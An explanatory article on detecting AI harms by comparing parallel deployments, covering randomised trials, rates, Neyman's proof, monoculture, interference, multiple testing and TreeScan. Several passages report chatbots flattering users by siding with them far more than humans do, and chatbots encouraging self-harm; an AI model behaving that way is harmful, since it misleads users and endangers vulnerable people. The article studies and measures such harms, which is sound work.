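# Comparing Harms Across AI Deployments Without Predicting Them in Advance

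## What it means to compare AI deployments instead of predicting harm

Comparing AI deployments is a way to look for harm after people have started using a system. Investigators record what happens to the users of two or more AI systems, or two versions of one system, over the same period, and check whether one group fares worse than another. More commonly, before people start using a system, developers, regulators or outside experts list the harms it might cause and test for each one. They don't test for harms nobody thought of, which may then be discovered only by luck. For example, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) recounts that OpenAI noticed the problems with a 2025 update to its GPT-4o model because enough users had posted about the same thing online.

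### The basic terms

A *deployment* is one AI system, or one version of it, used by a defined group of people or organisations. *Parallel deployments* are in use over the same period, so a holiday or an alarming news story affects the users of both. Google Cloud's *CCAI Platform conversational agent A/B testing* gives instructions for a simple case, in which a call centre uses one entry queue to send a chosen percentage of callers to virtual agent A and the rest to virtual agent B. Each agent's callers form one *arm* of the comparison.

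*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a hospital trial of AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles gave each of 238 physicians one of two commercial scribes or no scribe. The doctors without a scribe were the *no-AI arm*. An *outcome* is anything on record about people or events that could show harm, such as a crash, a complaint or a loneliness score. In this trial, the outcome was the time doctors spent on each note. Doctors with the scribe Nabla spent 9.5% less time than the no-AI arm. Doctors with the other scribe, DAX, spent 1.7% less, a difference that chance could easily produce.

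*Exposure* is the amount of use, such as the number of users, conversations or miles driven. It is often smaller than it looks. Doctors in the two scribe arms used the tool in only about a third of visits, and roughly 15% of the doctors never used it.

In a trial like this one, chance decides who gets which system. This *random assignment* means that the groups differ only by chance in everything else, including things nobody measured. If the doctors had chosen for themselves, the slowest writers might have been the most eager to try a scribe, and the comparison would have mixed the scribe's effect with the effect of their slow writing. *Confounding* is a difference between the groups, such as writing speed, that could explain the difference in outcomes and isn't the system used. *Attribution* means concluding that one deployment, rather than chance or the kind of people who used it, is responsible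 for a difference, and random assignment makes that conclusion safe.

### Listing harms beforehand

The listing approach has become fairly systematic. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that takes a short description of a planned system, such as one that screens job applicants, and has a language model propose the people it might affect. The tool pairs those people with ways the system could go wrong, such as rejecting a qualified candidate. For each pairing, it writes a short scenario ending in an unfinished sentence ("you may be harmed because..."), which paid crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 then complete. Five scenarios yielded 4,113 completions, and the researchers judged only 7% of them meaningless. The workers and GPT-3 together produced a wider range of harms than either did alone. Nine professionals in responsible AI read the results and found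 harms they believed they would not have thought of, but they also pointed out that somebody has to review thousands of examples.

The harms such a tool lists depend on how the question is set up. When the researchers wrote "financial strain" into the unfinished sentence, they got more harms to do with money and opportunity. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) constrained the answers further by asking 251 students, and GPT-4, to read scenarios about biased systems for diagnosis or hiring and tick up to two harms from a fixed list. For a patient facing a badly fitted diagnostic model, the most common answer was, unsurprisingly, damage to health and well-being, which 80% chose. Tantalaki and her colleagues left large-scale social harms off the list because these are hard to trace to particular design decisions, so no respondent could choose one. They say the answers show which harms people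 find plausible, not whether a bias causes them.

Some tools use past incidents to help developers list possible harms. Farsight, one of several tools that *RiskLens* (2026) surveys, retrieves reports of incidents that resemble what a developer is building. This should make the list more realistic, but it draws on harms that someone has already noticed.

Listing possible harms in advance has the large advantage that nobody has to get hurt first. A comparison finds a harm only after it has affected enough people to be measurable. To limit the damage, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests an approach borrowed from drug trials, starting with small, controlled field tests and expanding them gradually while looking for new risks and side effects. The two approaches can also be combined. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes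 two purposes for assessment after deployment, which are to check real outcomes against the earlier risk analysis and to identify risks that the analysis missed.

### Counts and rates

Suppose that system A has 300 recorded incidents and system B has 60. A looks five times worse. But A has 3 million users and B has 200,000, so the rates are:

- A: 300 / 3,000,000 = 1 per 10,000 users
- B: 60 / 200,000 = 3 per 10,000 users

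B's rate is three times A's. If incidents affect users independently of one another, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 2.3 to 4, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap.

Even so, the rates do not yet show that B is the more dangerous system, because the threefold gap could come entirely from who uses each one. If every incident involves a teenager, and teenagers make up 10% of A's users and 30% of B's, then A has 300,000 teenage users and B has 60,000. The rate among teenagers is then 1 per 1,000 on both systems.

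The choice of denominator also matters. If A's users hold 10 conversations each and B's hold 30, both systems have 1 incident per 100,000 conversations. B is then worse per user but not per conversation. The right figure depends on why B's users talk more. If they were already talkative, the figure per conversation is fairer. If B causes the extra conversations, dividing by conversations hides part of B's effect on its users.

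*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a raw count of incidents mixes up three quantities: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. The paper tries to separate the last two for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. It estimates that conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thinking, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while conversations in which users sought support on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million. By these estimates, the total harm grew by about two-thirds, while the share of support-seeking conversations that went badly fell from about 60% to about 33%.

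These rough numbers apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, and in the researchers' own uncertainty model, the probability that use was growing while harm per use was falling was only 59%. But the example shows that more people can come to harm even as each use becomes safer. It also shows that working with rates still requires knowing what to count. The method begins with a precise question about a named harm, and Mengesha and colleagues accept that it "will not identify emergent harm mechanisms".

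### The case for a permanent control group

Nobody can explain in detail why a large AI model gave a particular answer. In January 2024, regulators and AI providers were putting much of their effort into explainability, the ability to account for how a system reaches its decisions. That month, O'Brien and Edelman argued in *How important is explainability?*, published by the technology news site VentureBeat, that this may be nearly impossible for the most complex models, and perhaps not even meaningful. They said regulators should pay more attention to outcomes.

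O'Brien and Edelman start from the clinical trial. One group receives a treatment and a control group does not, and since the groups are otherwise alike, a difference in outcomes must come from the treatment. They doubt that this design suits AI, because developers keep retraining their systems and each retraining can bring new risks. They propose something closer to the *A/B test*, in which a company randomly assigns live users to different versions of a product. Microsoft ran such tests continuously on its search engine Bing, and companies like it may now have thousands running at once. O'Brien and Edelman think these tests could detect discrimination as well as measure clicks and sales. Where many AI systems act on the same users, they write, continuous measurement against a control group "can determine which AI treatment caused the harm".

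This seems right in principle, but it requires more than a single control group. If a bank gives the same customers a new pricing model and a new chatbot, and withholds both from one control group, a rise in complaints could come from either. The bank has to randomise each system separately, so that some customers get one without the other. Constant retraining is also a problem. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists mid-study model updates as a threat to attribution and advises researchers to hold the version fixed. O'Brien and Edelman treat the same updates as the reason to keep measuring. A company could accommodate both views if it logged which version each user had and treated every version as a separate deployment.

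O'Brien also had a commercial interest in the idea. She was chief data officer and head of product at Afiniti, which sells AI that matches callers with agents in call centres. Afiniti advertises this kind of measurement. It typically switches its AI on for 20 minutes and off for 5, throughout the day, and uses the "off" periods as the control group. Her interest does not make the argument wrong, but Afiniti's sales material suggests which outcomes a company is likely to record. It calls gains in customer satisfaction and empathy "hard to quantify" and effects on revenue and cost "precisely measurable". If the software left callers more upset but no less profitable, comparing revenue would not reveal it.

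### No mechanism, or no prediction?

The worked example in the article concerns a bank that fears its new algorithm for pricing personal loans is unfair to women. The bank prices some customers' loans with the new algorithm and others' with the model it has relied on for 20 years, then looks at the gap between men and women in each group. To put invented numbers on it: if women pay 0.6 percentage points more than men under the new algorithm and 0.2 points more under the old one, the new algorithm has added 0.4 points. The bank can learn this without any idea of how the algorithm arrives at its prices. (If the gap were 0.6 points in both groups, the comparison would find nothing, and women would still be paying more.)

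But the bank suspected a particular harm to a particular group before the experiment began. O'Brien and Edelman say the same of medicine, where avoiding harm from a new therapy means one must "first identify what the potential harm might be". Their bank example therefore supports the claim that comparison needs no *mechanism*, the chain of causes by which a system produces a harm. It doesn't support the claim that comparison needs no *ex ante harm prediction*, which means naming the specific harm to look for before deployment.

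The two claims are independent, though it is easy to mistake one for the other. A company might know exactly how its training made a chatbot more flattering without having considered how flattery affects a user who is losing touch with reality. The bank, by contrast, has named a harm but has not identified a mechanism.

A comparison can reveal a harm that nobody predicted, provided someone chose to measure the relevant outcome. In a 2025 trial that Lobentanzer reviews, the evaluation group METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks, with and without the AI tools of the time. The programmers expected the tools to make them 24% faster, while economists expected 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The programmers were 19% slower with the tools. None of these groups had foreseen the harm, if a slowdown counts as one, but METR found it because it had chosen to record time.

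Medicine goes further than this, and further than O'Brien and Edelman allow. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) defines an adverse event as "any untoward medical occurrence" in a patient exposed to a medicine, whether or not anyone thinks the medicine caused it. The event counts as "unexpected" if the product's labelling does not include it. A doctor can report an event without having predicted it or having a mechanism in mind. The checklist for reporting harms in randomised trials, which *Side-effects of mdma-assisted psychotherapy* applies to eight studies, also has separate items for outcomes that researchers defined in advance and for how they identified any others. Practice lags behind the rules. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 184 drug trials in which 28% did not describe how researchers collected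 data on harms, and it warns that trials usually have too few participants and too short a follow-up to estimate harms well.

Comparing AI deployments without predicting harms has drawbacks. Looking for effects after the data are collected makes false discoveries much more likely, which is why many journals require researchers to register their hypothesis before a field experiment, as *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) explains. Someone also has to judge which differences are bad, and the same outcome can measure harm in one study and benefit in another. For example, heart attacks are a possible harm in a trial of anti-inflammatory drugs, while fewer heart attacks are the hoped-for benefit in a trial of aspirin for people at cardiac risk.

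If the bank accepted those drawbacks, it could still drop its prediction and compare the two pricing models without assuming where they would differ. It could compare them across customers' ages, postcodes and incomes, and across later events such as missed payments and complaints. It might well find a harm that nobody had named. But if it had never recorded which customers were women, the comparison could not have shown that women were paying more.

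## What a difference between deployments proves when nobody knows the mechanism

The bank's finding that its new algorithm widened the gap between men and women rests on a theorem that the statistician Jerzy Neyman proved in 1923. The proof is only a few lines long and shows what such a finding depends on.

### Two outcomes for each person

Suppose four people could each use chatbot A or chatbot B for a month, after which a researcher measures how lonely they are on a ten-point scale. Each person has one score they would end up with under A and another they would end up with under B. Statisticians call these the person's *potential outcomes*. With invented numbers:

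| Person | Loneliness with A | Loneliness with B | Effect of A rather than B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | +2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | +3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Average | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The researcher never sees this whole table, because Person 1 spends the month with either A or B and gives only one of the two scores. Having everyone use A in May and B in June does not solve the problem. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats the same person at two different times as two separate cases, because a headache that goes away after an aspirin might have gone away anyway.

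The researcher therefore can't know the effect on any one person, but can estimate the average effect. Say the researcher draws two of the four names at random and gives those people A. If the names are 1 and 2, the A and B groups both average 4.5, so the difference is 0. The other five possible draws give differences of 2.5, −0.5, 2.5, −0.5 and 2. The average of all six is exactly 1, the true average effect. Statisticians call an estimate like this *unbiased* because, although any single draw can miss, the errors cancel out over all possible draws.

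The general proof works the same way. Take n people, of whom m get A at random, and let Zᵢ be 1 if person i gets A and 0 if they get B. The difference between the group averages is

(1/m) Σ Zᵢ Yᵢ(A) − (1/(n−m)) Σ (1−Zᵢ) Yᵢ(B)

The potential outcomes Yᵢ(A) and Yᵢ(B) are fixed numbers, and only Zᵢ is random. Everyone has the same probability, m/n, of getting A, so over all possible draws Zᵢ averages m/n and 1−Zᵢ averages (n−m)/n. Putting these in cancels the m and the n−m and leaves

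(1/n) Σ Yᵢ(A) − (1/n) Σ Yᵢ(B)

which is the average outcome if everyone used A, minus the average if everyone used B.

Nothing in these lines refers to how A works. A could be a language model, a pill or a horoscope. Nor do they say which outcome Y is, so the result holds for missed payments or hospital visits as well as for loneliness, including outcomes that nobody expected to differ. (Looking through many outcomes and reporting the ones that differ creates a separate problem, which the next section covers.)

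The random draw is essential, however. The textbook simulates 500 patients and a treatment that makes them worse by about 0.5 points on average. A "perfect doctor" knows how each patient will respond and treats only those the treatment won't harm. Treated patients then do 2.17 points better than untreated ones, so a harmful treatment looks beneficial. When a doctor decides by coin flip instead, the difference is −0.55, close to the true average. People who choose their own chatbot are a little like the perfect doctor, since they tend to stay with one that suits them.

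An unbiased estimate can still be a poor one. Deaton and Cartwright, an economist and a philosopher of science, point out that randomisation does not make the groups equal in everything but the treatment, and does not guarantee a precise answer. In two of the six draws above, A looks like the less lonely choice. With thousands of users the spread becomes much smaller. Neyman's formula for its variance is

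S²(A)/m + S²(B)/(n−m) − S²(effect)/n

where each S² measures how much a quantity varies from person to person. Nobody can estimate the last term, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same person. Researchers usually leave it out, which makes their margin of error too wide. In the example, the true variance is 1.83, and the shortened formula gives 2.67 on average. This is normally a harmless kind of caution, but the textbook warns that it can be a problem with side effects, where caution means reporting too little harm. The error is largest when the effect varies most between people, for example when a system helps some users and hurts others.

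### The whole system, and only the version tested

In *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2017), Deaton and Cartwright say that because randomized trials need so little prior knowledge, they are useful for persuading a distrustful audience. A regulator who doubts a company's account of its own model is such an audience. Deaton and Cartwright also say that needing so little knowledge is a disadvantage for science, which has to find out "why things work" to build on earlier results. For AI deployments, this disadvantage matters as soon as someone wants to fix the harm.

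Suppose version A combines a new model with a memory of past conversations, and version B has the old model and no memory. A's users report more distress. The experiment has shown that the package causes distress, but not whether to remove the model or the memory. A *factorial design* splits up the package by randomising each component separately. Here that takes four arms, with these invented rates of distress reports per 1,000 users:

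| | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4 | 5 |
| New model | 4 | 11 |

The difference between A (11) and B (4) is 7. In the other two arms, memory adds 1 with the old model, and the new model adds nothing without memory. The remaining 6 appear only when the new model and memory are combined, so turning off memory or returning to the old model would remove most of the harm. The company can act on this even though it still doesn't know why the combination upsets people.

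Each user in a factorial design provides data on both the model and memory, so the design needs fewer users than two separate experiments. But each additional component doubles the number of arms, and ten components would need 1,024. The company also has to cooperate, since an outside researcher can usually assign people to a finished product but can't swap its parts.

The proof also assumes that "A" refers to one version of the product throughout the experiment. Textbooks call this assumption *consistency*, and an update during the experiment violates it. If the product is updated afterward, the finding still holds, but it describes the old version. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as evidence about a specific configuration, not about the effects of AI in general.

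*Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) works out how much a hospital can learn about a new version of software from an old trial. Its main example is software that monitors patients and alerts doctors to possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Suppose a trial has randomly assigned hospitals to version 1, version 2 or no software, and the supplier now offers version 3. If version 3 would treat a patient as one of the tested versions did, the trial provides relevant outcomes. If version 3 would raise an alert for a kind of patient who never got one in the trial, it provides none, and survival for those patients could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Combining the trial's outcomes with the best and worst cases for those patients gives upper and lower bounds on survival under version 3.

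The bounds need two further assumptions. Given the same alert, patients must do at least as well when it comes from a more accurate version, presumably because doctors trust that version more. When the software issues no alert, doctors must act as they would without it. Researchers can check both assumptions in a trial with at least two versions by comparing patients on whom the versions agreed. Chen and Oberst therefore advise hospitals to test several models at once, and the same reasoning supports running parallel deployments even when nobody suspects a harm.

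Chen and Oberst also use a simulation to show why accuracy is a poor substitute for outcomes. The simulation has four equally common types of patient and two candidates for version 3. One candidate predicts the disease correctly 62.5% of the time, and 48% of its patients survive. The other is right 47.5% of the time, but 71% of its patients survive. The more accurate candidate raises many of its alerts for the patients most likely to fall ill, and those alerts help them little. Chen and Oberst suggest that doctors may already be watching such obvious cases. No version in the trial had raised alerts for those patients, so the bounds for the more accurate candidate are at least 25 percentage points apart.

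*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) found only 46–65% concordance between successive model versions in three real cases. Concordance is probably lower for chatbots, because a chatbot rarely gives exactly the reply its predecessor would have given. Bounds that rely on identical outputs would then be too wide to be useful.

Earlier evidence can still be useful after an update. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) distinguishes the model and interface of a tutoring program, which change quickly, from functions such as giving feedback, which change more slowly. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) notes that a later model may perform much like an earlier one. But a company needs some idea of what caused an effect to decide which changes matter. If it knew that the memory feature was upsetting its users, it could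 guess that an update to the interface had left the harm in place. If it doesn't know the mechanism even roughly, the safest course is to run the comparison again.

### Harms that every arm shares

Comparing two deployments also leaves a gap that no number of users can fill. Write H(A) for the average harm among people who use A, H(B) for those who use B, and H(0) for people who use no AI. The harm that A causes is H(A) − H(0), and the harm that B causes is H(B) − H(0). A comparison of A with B measures the difference between these:

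[H(A) − H(0)] − [H(B) − H(0)] = H(A) − H(B)

Any harm that both deployments share, H(0), cancels out when we compare them. If two chatbots each raise loneliness by 2 points, the difference between them is zero, just as it would be if both were harmless. A larger experiment would estimate that difference more precisely, but it still couldn't distinguish the two cases.

In one such case, reported by Stanford University (2026), researchers gave 11 AI models requests for personal advice, including dilemmas from Reddit, and recorded how often the models sided with the user. All 11 did so more often than human respondents, by 49% on average. Comparing the models only with one another would have shown which sided with users most often, but not that all of them did so more often than people.

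*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different AI models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. It used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford test collection, and the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from the website Hugging Face. For each pair of models, it counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. The average was 60% on HELM, where picking at random among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% on Hugging Face, where it would give 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

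Kim and colleagues then simulated a job market in which each firm uses a language model to rank the same applicants and interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each of the 20 firms used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some applicants are unsuited to the job and 20 perfect recruiters would reject them too, so the 20% doesn't measure harm. But it illustrates how a comparison can miss a shared harm. The firms' interview rates are identical because every firm interviews a quarter of its applicants. Nobody would notice the people rejected everywhere without linking the firms' records.

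*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) questions how much of this agreement is surprising. (*Monoculture* means many decision-makers relying on the same or very similar algorithms, and Garg is an author of both papers.) Its main point is that some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. Now suppose both models always get the easy half of the questions right, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right on each question in the hard half. Each model's overall accuracy is still 80%, but they are now both right or both wrong on 76% of questions, even though the models are unrelated.

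When Jo and colleagues controlled for difficulty in the HELM data, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which tested how well language models understand their teammates, also found difficulty important. Difficulty and each model's accuracy were enough to predict joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent.

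But "difficult" here means that many of the models got the question wrong. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will look hard, and the method will attribute their agreement to difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models looked unrelated to one another, and their similarity emerged only as models from other companies were added. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that the HELM data can't settle whether there is a monoculture, but that the Hugging Face models do show some, grouping by who built them rather than by what they are good at.

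If two chatbots give the same people equally dangerous advice, the difference between them is zero, whether they learned the error from the same data or the question was just hard. But the cause affects which comparison would reveal the harm. A chatbot built another way might avoid an error that comes from shared training, so comparing it with the first two could expose the problem. It would probably still get a hard question wrong, and then only a comparison with people or with no AI would reveal the harm.

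Comparing dissimilar systems seems to help somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how differently 38 models construct their answers to open-ended prompts. On all ten separate tests, pairs of models that differed more shared fewer wrong answers, after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22.

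Even very accurate systems can fail the same people. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) consider a small group of qualified applicants who make up a share p of the population. The probability that N training examples include none of them is (1−p)^N. If the group is 1 in 1,000 and the data cover 1,000 people, it is about 37%. Every model trained on those data may then reject the group with little loss of accuracy, because the group is so small. With five times as much data, the probability of missing the group falls below 1%.

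*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that monoculture may make discrimination easier to detect, because if all employers use one algorithm, hiring outcomes trace back to a single ranking. This is plausible, but with no second algorithm for comparison, we would have to detect discrimination by comparing how the one algorithm ranks different groups of people.

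### What the chatbot replaces

Adding a no-AI arm is the obvious way to detect harms that the deployments share, but the size of the harm it shows depends on what people do instead of using a chatbot. Tappin works through several examples in the 2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* In one experiment on loneliness, participants spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to a stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Loneliness fell by about the same amount in the GPT-3 and stranger groups, and did not fall in the other two. GPT-3 therefore looks helpful compared with YouTube and no better than a stranger. It might have looked harmful compared with seeing friends, but the experiment had no such arm.

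A control group can also be worse off than people normally are. In a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment, people with clinical symptoms improved more over four weeks than a control group on a waiting list. Critics objected that being on a waiting list may itself make people worse, which would exaggerate Therabot's benefit. Tappin adds that some patients' real alternative to a chatbot may be months of waiting, and for them the comparison is fair.

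The finding about flattery has the same difficulty. The human respondents in that research were advice columnists and strangers on the internet, and a friend or spouse might take the user's side more often than either. In another part of the study, participants discussed a real conflict with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot, and those who got the flattering one became more convinced that they were right. In one experiment, though, the researchers had told the non-flattering chatbot to regard the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Without the flattering chatbot, few people would have turned to an adviser like that.

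Tappin argues that the right comparator depends on the question. If a company is deciding whether to withdraw an update, the right comparison is with the previous version, because that is what users would otherwise get. If a legislature is deciding whether to ban companion chatbots, the relevant comparison is with whatever people would do instead. A could easily be worse than B and still better than an evening alone. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative AI that causes people, in a harmful way, to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". Tappin found no explanation in the Act or its guidelines of what "otherwise" refers to.

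Researchers can directly observe what people do without AI by having them give it up for a while, as in a trial described under "Independent randomised trials of chatbot use". But this shows only what a person does without a chatbot while everyone else still has one. Tappin notes that once most people use chatbots, the friend you would have called may be "busy with their bot".

### Harm to people who use something else, or nothing

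The busy friend is an example of *interference*, in which one person's outcome depends on which system other people use. In the loneliness table, each person had two potential outcomes. *Unbiased estimation for additive exposure models* (2022) uses a more general notation, in which a person's outcome depends on the whole list of who got which system. With four people and two chatbots there are 16 such lists, so each person has up to 16 potential outcomes, and "the effect of A" no longer has a single meaning.

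Suppose chatbot A is so absorbing that its users neglect their friends. A person's own use of A doesn't affect their loneliness, but they become lonelier in proportion to the share of their friends who use it, by 2 points if all of them do. A company randomly gives half its users A and the other half B, which has no such effect. Everyone's friends are split about evenly between the two, so everyone becomes about 1 point lonelier, and average loneliness is the same in both groups. The company finds no difference and gives A to everybody, and loneliness rises by another point.

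Randomising whole communities would reveal the harm. If friends mostly live in the same town, and some towns get A while others get B, the A towns end up almost 2 points lonelier. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends randomising the groups within which people affect one another, such as teams or school classes. The estimate is much less precise, though, because 20 towns with 1,000 people each provide only 20 random draws instead of 20,000. The researcher also has to survey people in each town who use neither chatbot, because they may be the loneliest of all and no AI company has any record of them.

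Interference can also create a misleading difference between agents. Suppose AI agents book time on a shared computer for researchers, and agent A requests time more aggressively than agent B. In a mixed group, A's users get 60 hours each and B's users get 40, so A looks 20 hours better. But if everyone used the same agent, whether A or B, each researcher would get 50 hours. In practice, giving everyone A might even leave them worse off. *Worse Together* (2026) tested AI agents in four simulated settings and found that giving each user a separate agent often produced worse results than having one coordinator serve them all. It lists researchers who share a computing budget among the situations where this is likely to matter.

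### When attribution holds

An investigator who knows nothing about the mechanism can still attribute a difference to one deployment if several conditions hold:

- **Chance decided who got which system, and everyone stays in their assigned group for the analysis.** Some doctors in the scribe trial never opened their scribe. They still belong in the scribe arm, because dropping them would leave a group of willing doctors to compare with doctors of every kind. Where chance did not decide, the investigator has to rule out confounding by other means, which "Comparisons without random assignment" discusses.
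- **The groups really did use different things.** If 30% of a no-AI arm use a chatbot anyway, and it affects everyone equally, the measured difference is only 70% of the true effect.
- **Each system stayed the same, or the investigator knows which version each person had.** Otherwise the result is an average over several products, one of which may have caused all the harm.
- **People in one arm did not affect people in the other.** If they could have, the investigator needs to have randomised whole groups.
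- **The difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce.** The threshold has to rise with the number of outcomes examined.
- **Someone recorded the outcome, and in the same way in both arms.** If A has a button for reporting distress and B does not, A will have more reports. If distressed users abandon A and the company measures only those who remain, A will look safer than it is.

Recording the outcome may be the easiest condition for companies to overlook, because they already record so much. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the flattery study, found that participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that tracked only ratings and return visits would have concluded that flattery was an improvement. The researchers found the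 harm because they also asked participants whether they ought to apologise.

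## Searching thousands of outcomes for a harm nobody named

A company that tracks only ratings and return visits could also record outcomes such as how its users sleep, what they spend, how often they see friends and whether they visit a doctor. It could then compare two versions of its chatbot on all of them, without deciding beforehand which matter. But if it compares enough outcomes, some will differ even when the two versions are identical.

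### False signals

By convention, researchers take a difference seriously if its *p-value*, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, is below 0.05. Such a difference is a *signal*, which is worth investigating but not yet established as a harm. With one outcome and two identical versions, this rule gives a false signal 5% of the time. With 20 unrelated outcomes, the probability of at least one false signal is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 1,000 outcomes, the company should expect about 50 false signals, and a single real harm would be hard to pick out among them. Statisticians call this the *multiple testing* problem.

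The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 outcomes, the p-value has to be below 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. The probability of even one false signal in the whole search is then at most 5%, whether or not the outcomes are related. But many real harms will also fail to meet such a strict threshold.

A more lenient approach allows some false signals but limits the *false discovery rate*, the average share of signals that are false. The usual procedure ranks the p-values of m outcomes from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a threshold of 0.05 × k/m. Every outcome up to the last one at or below its threshold counts as a signal. Suppose five outcomes have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.70. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, so only the first is a signal. The lenient thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04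 and 0.05, so the first three are signals. The extra false signals are often acceptable if someone will investigate each signal anyway.

Both corrections treat outcomes as separate, but real outcomes overlap. Someone who can't sleep is also more likely to feel tired and miss work. Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*, note that both corrections are too strict when outcomes are correlated. Testing outcomes separately also makes it easy to miss a harm spread across several narrow outcomes, each too rare to produce a signal.

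### Testing every branch of a tree

Drug-safety researchers can deal with both problems using the *tree-based scan statistic*, usually called TreeScan after its free software. According to *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the statistician Martin Kulldorff and his colleagues proposed it in 2003 for studying deaths from occupational disease, and researchers first applied it to drug side effects in 2013.

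The method arranges outcomes in a tree. Narrow outcomes are the leaves, related leaves join into a branch, and branches join into larger ones. Suppose a company randomly assigns equal numbers of users to chatbots A and B and records three kinds of sleep problem, counting each user once. With invented numbers:

| Outcome | Events with A | Events with B | Log-likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble falling asleep | 15 | 6 | 2.0 |
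| Waking in the night | 14 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Nightmares | 13 | 6 | 1.3 |
| **All sleep problems** | **42** | **18** | **4.9** |

The last column measures how badly chance explains the split. If arm A has a events, arm B has b events, and a share s of the users are in arm A, then the *log-likelihood ratio* is

a × ln[(a/(a+b)) / s] + b × ln[(b/(a+b)) / (1−s)]

provided A has more than its share of the events. Otherwise it is zero. For the whole branch, A has 42 of the 60 events, or 70%, when equal arms would lead us to expect 50%:

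42 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 18 × ln(0.3/0.5) = 14.13 − 9.19 = 4.94

The observed split is therefore about 140 (e^4.94) times more probable if each event has a 70% chance of falling in arm A than if it has a 50% chance. The branch looks remarkable even though none of its three leaves does alone.

Whether 4.9 is enough depends on how many other branches the company examined. If the chatbots are identical, a branch with 60 events will split at least this unevenly toward A about once in 750 tries. A split this uneven would be convincing for a single outcome chosen in advance, but in a tree with a thousand such branches, we should expect about one by chance.

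TreeScan settles the question by simulation:

1. Compute the log-likelihood ratio for every leaf and branch, and note the largest.
2. Reassign the users to A and B at random, keeping each person's outcomes together, and note the largest ratio in these new data.
3. Repeat the second step 9,999 times.
4. Rank the real maximum among all 10,000. If it comes 300th, its p-value is 300/10,000, or 0.03.

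The re-randomised data contain no effect of the chatbot, so their maxima show how large the maximum for this tree tends to be by chance. If 2,000 of them exceed 4.9, the sleep branch has a p-value of about 0.2 and is not a signal. The re-randomised data contain the same overlaps between outcomes as the real data, so nobody has to work out how the outcomes are related. The formula detects only harms that are more common with A, so a company that is equally unsure about both versions has to run the scan again with the arms swapped and adjust for the second search.

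### What scans have found in drug data

In *A novel data mining application to detect safety signals* (2021), Fralick, Kulldorff and colleagues tested the method on canagliflozin, a diabetes drug approved in the United States in 2013. They used insurance records from its first two and a half years on the market, before the public knew of its possible risks. In one comparison, they matched 44,733 people starting canagliflozin with 99,458 similar people starting a DPP4 inhibitor, a drug from another class. A second comparison used a different class of drug.

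Among hospital and emergency diagnoses, one serious harm stood out in both comparisons. This was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, which was a little over twice as common with canagliflozin. In the first comparison, the tree made the difference between finding it and missing it. The narrow code for ketoacidosis in type 2 diabetes had a log-likelihood ratio of 6.6 and an adjusted p-value of 0.23. The broader code one level up, which covers all diabetic ketoacidosis, had a ratio of 8.0 and a p-value of 0.043. (The sleep branch, at 4.9, would have had no chance in that tree.)

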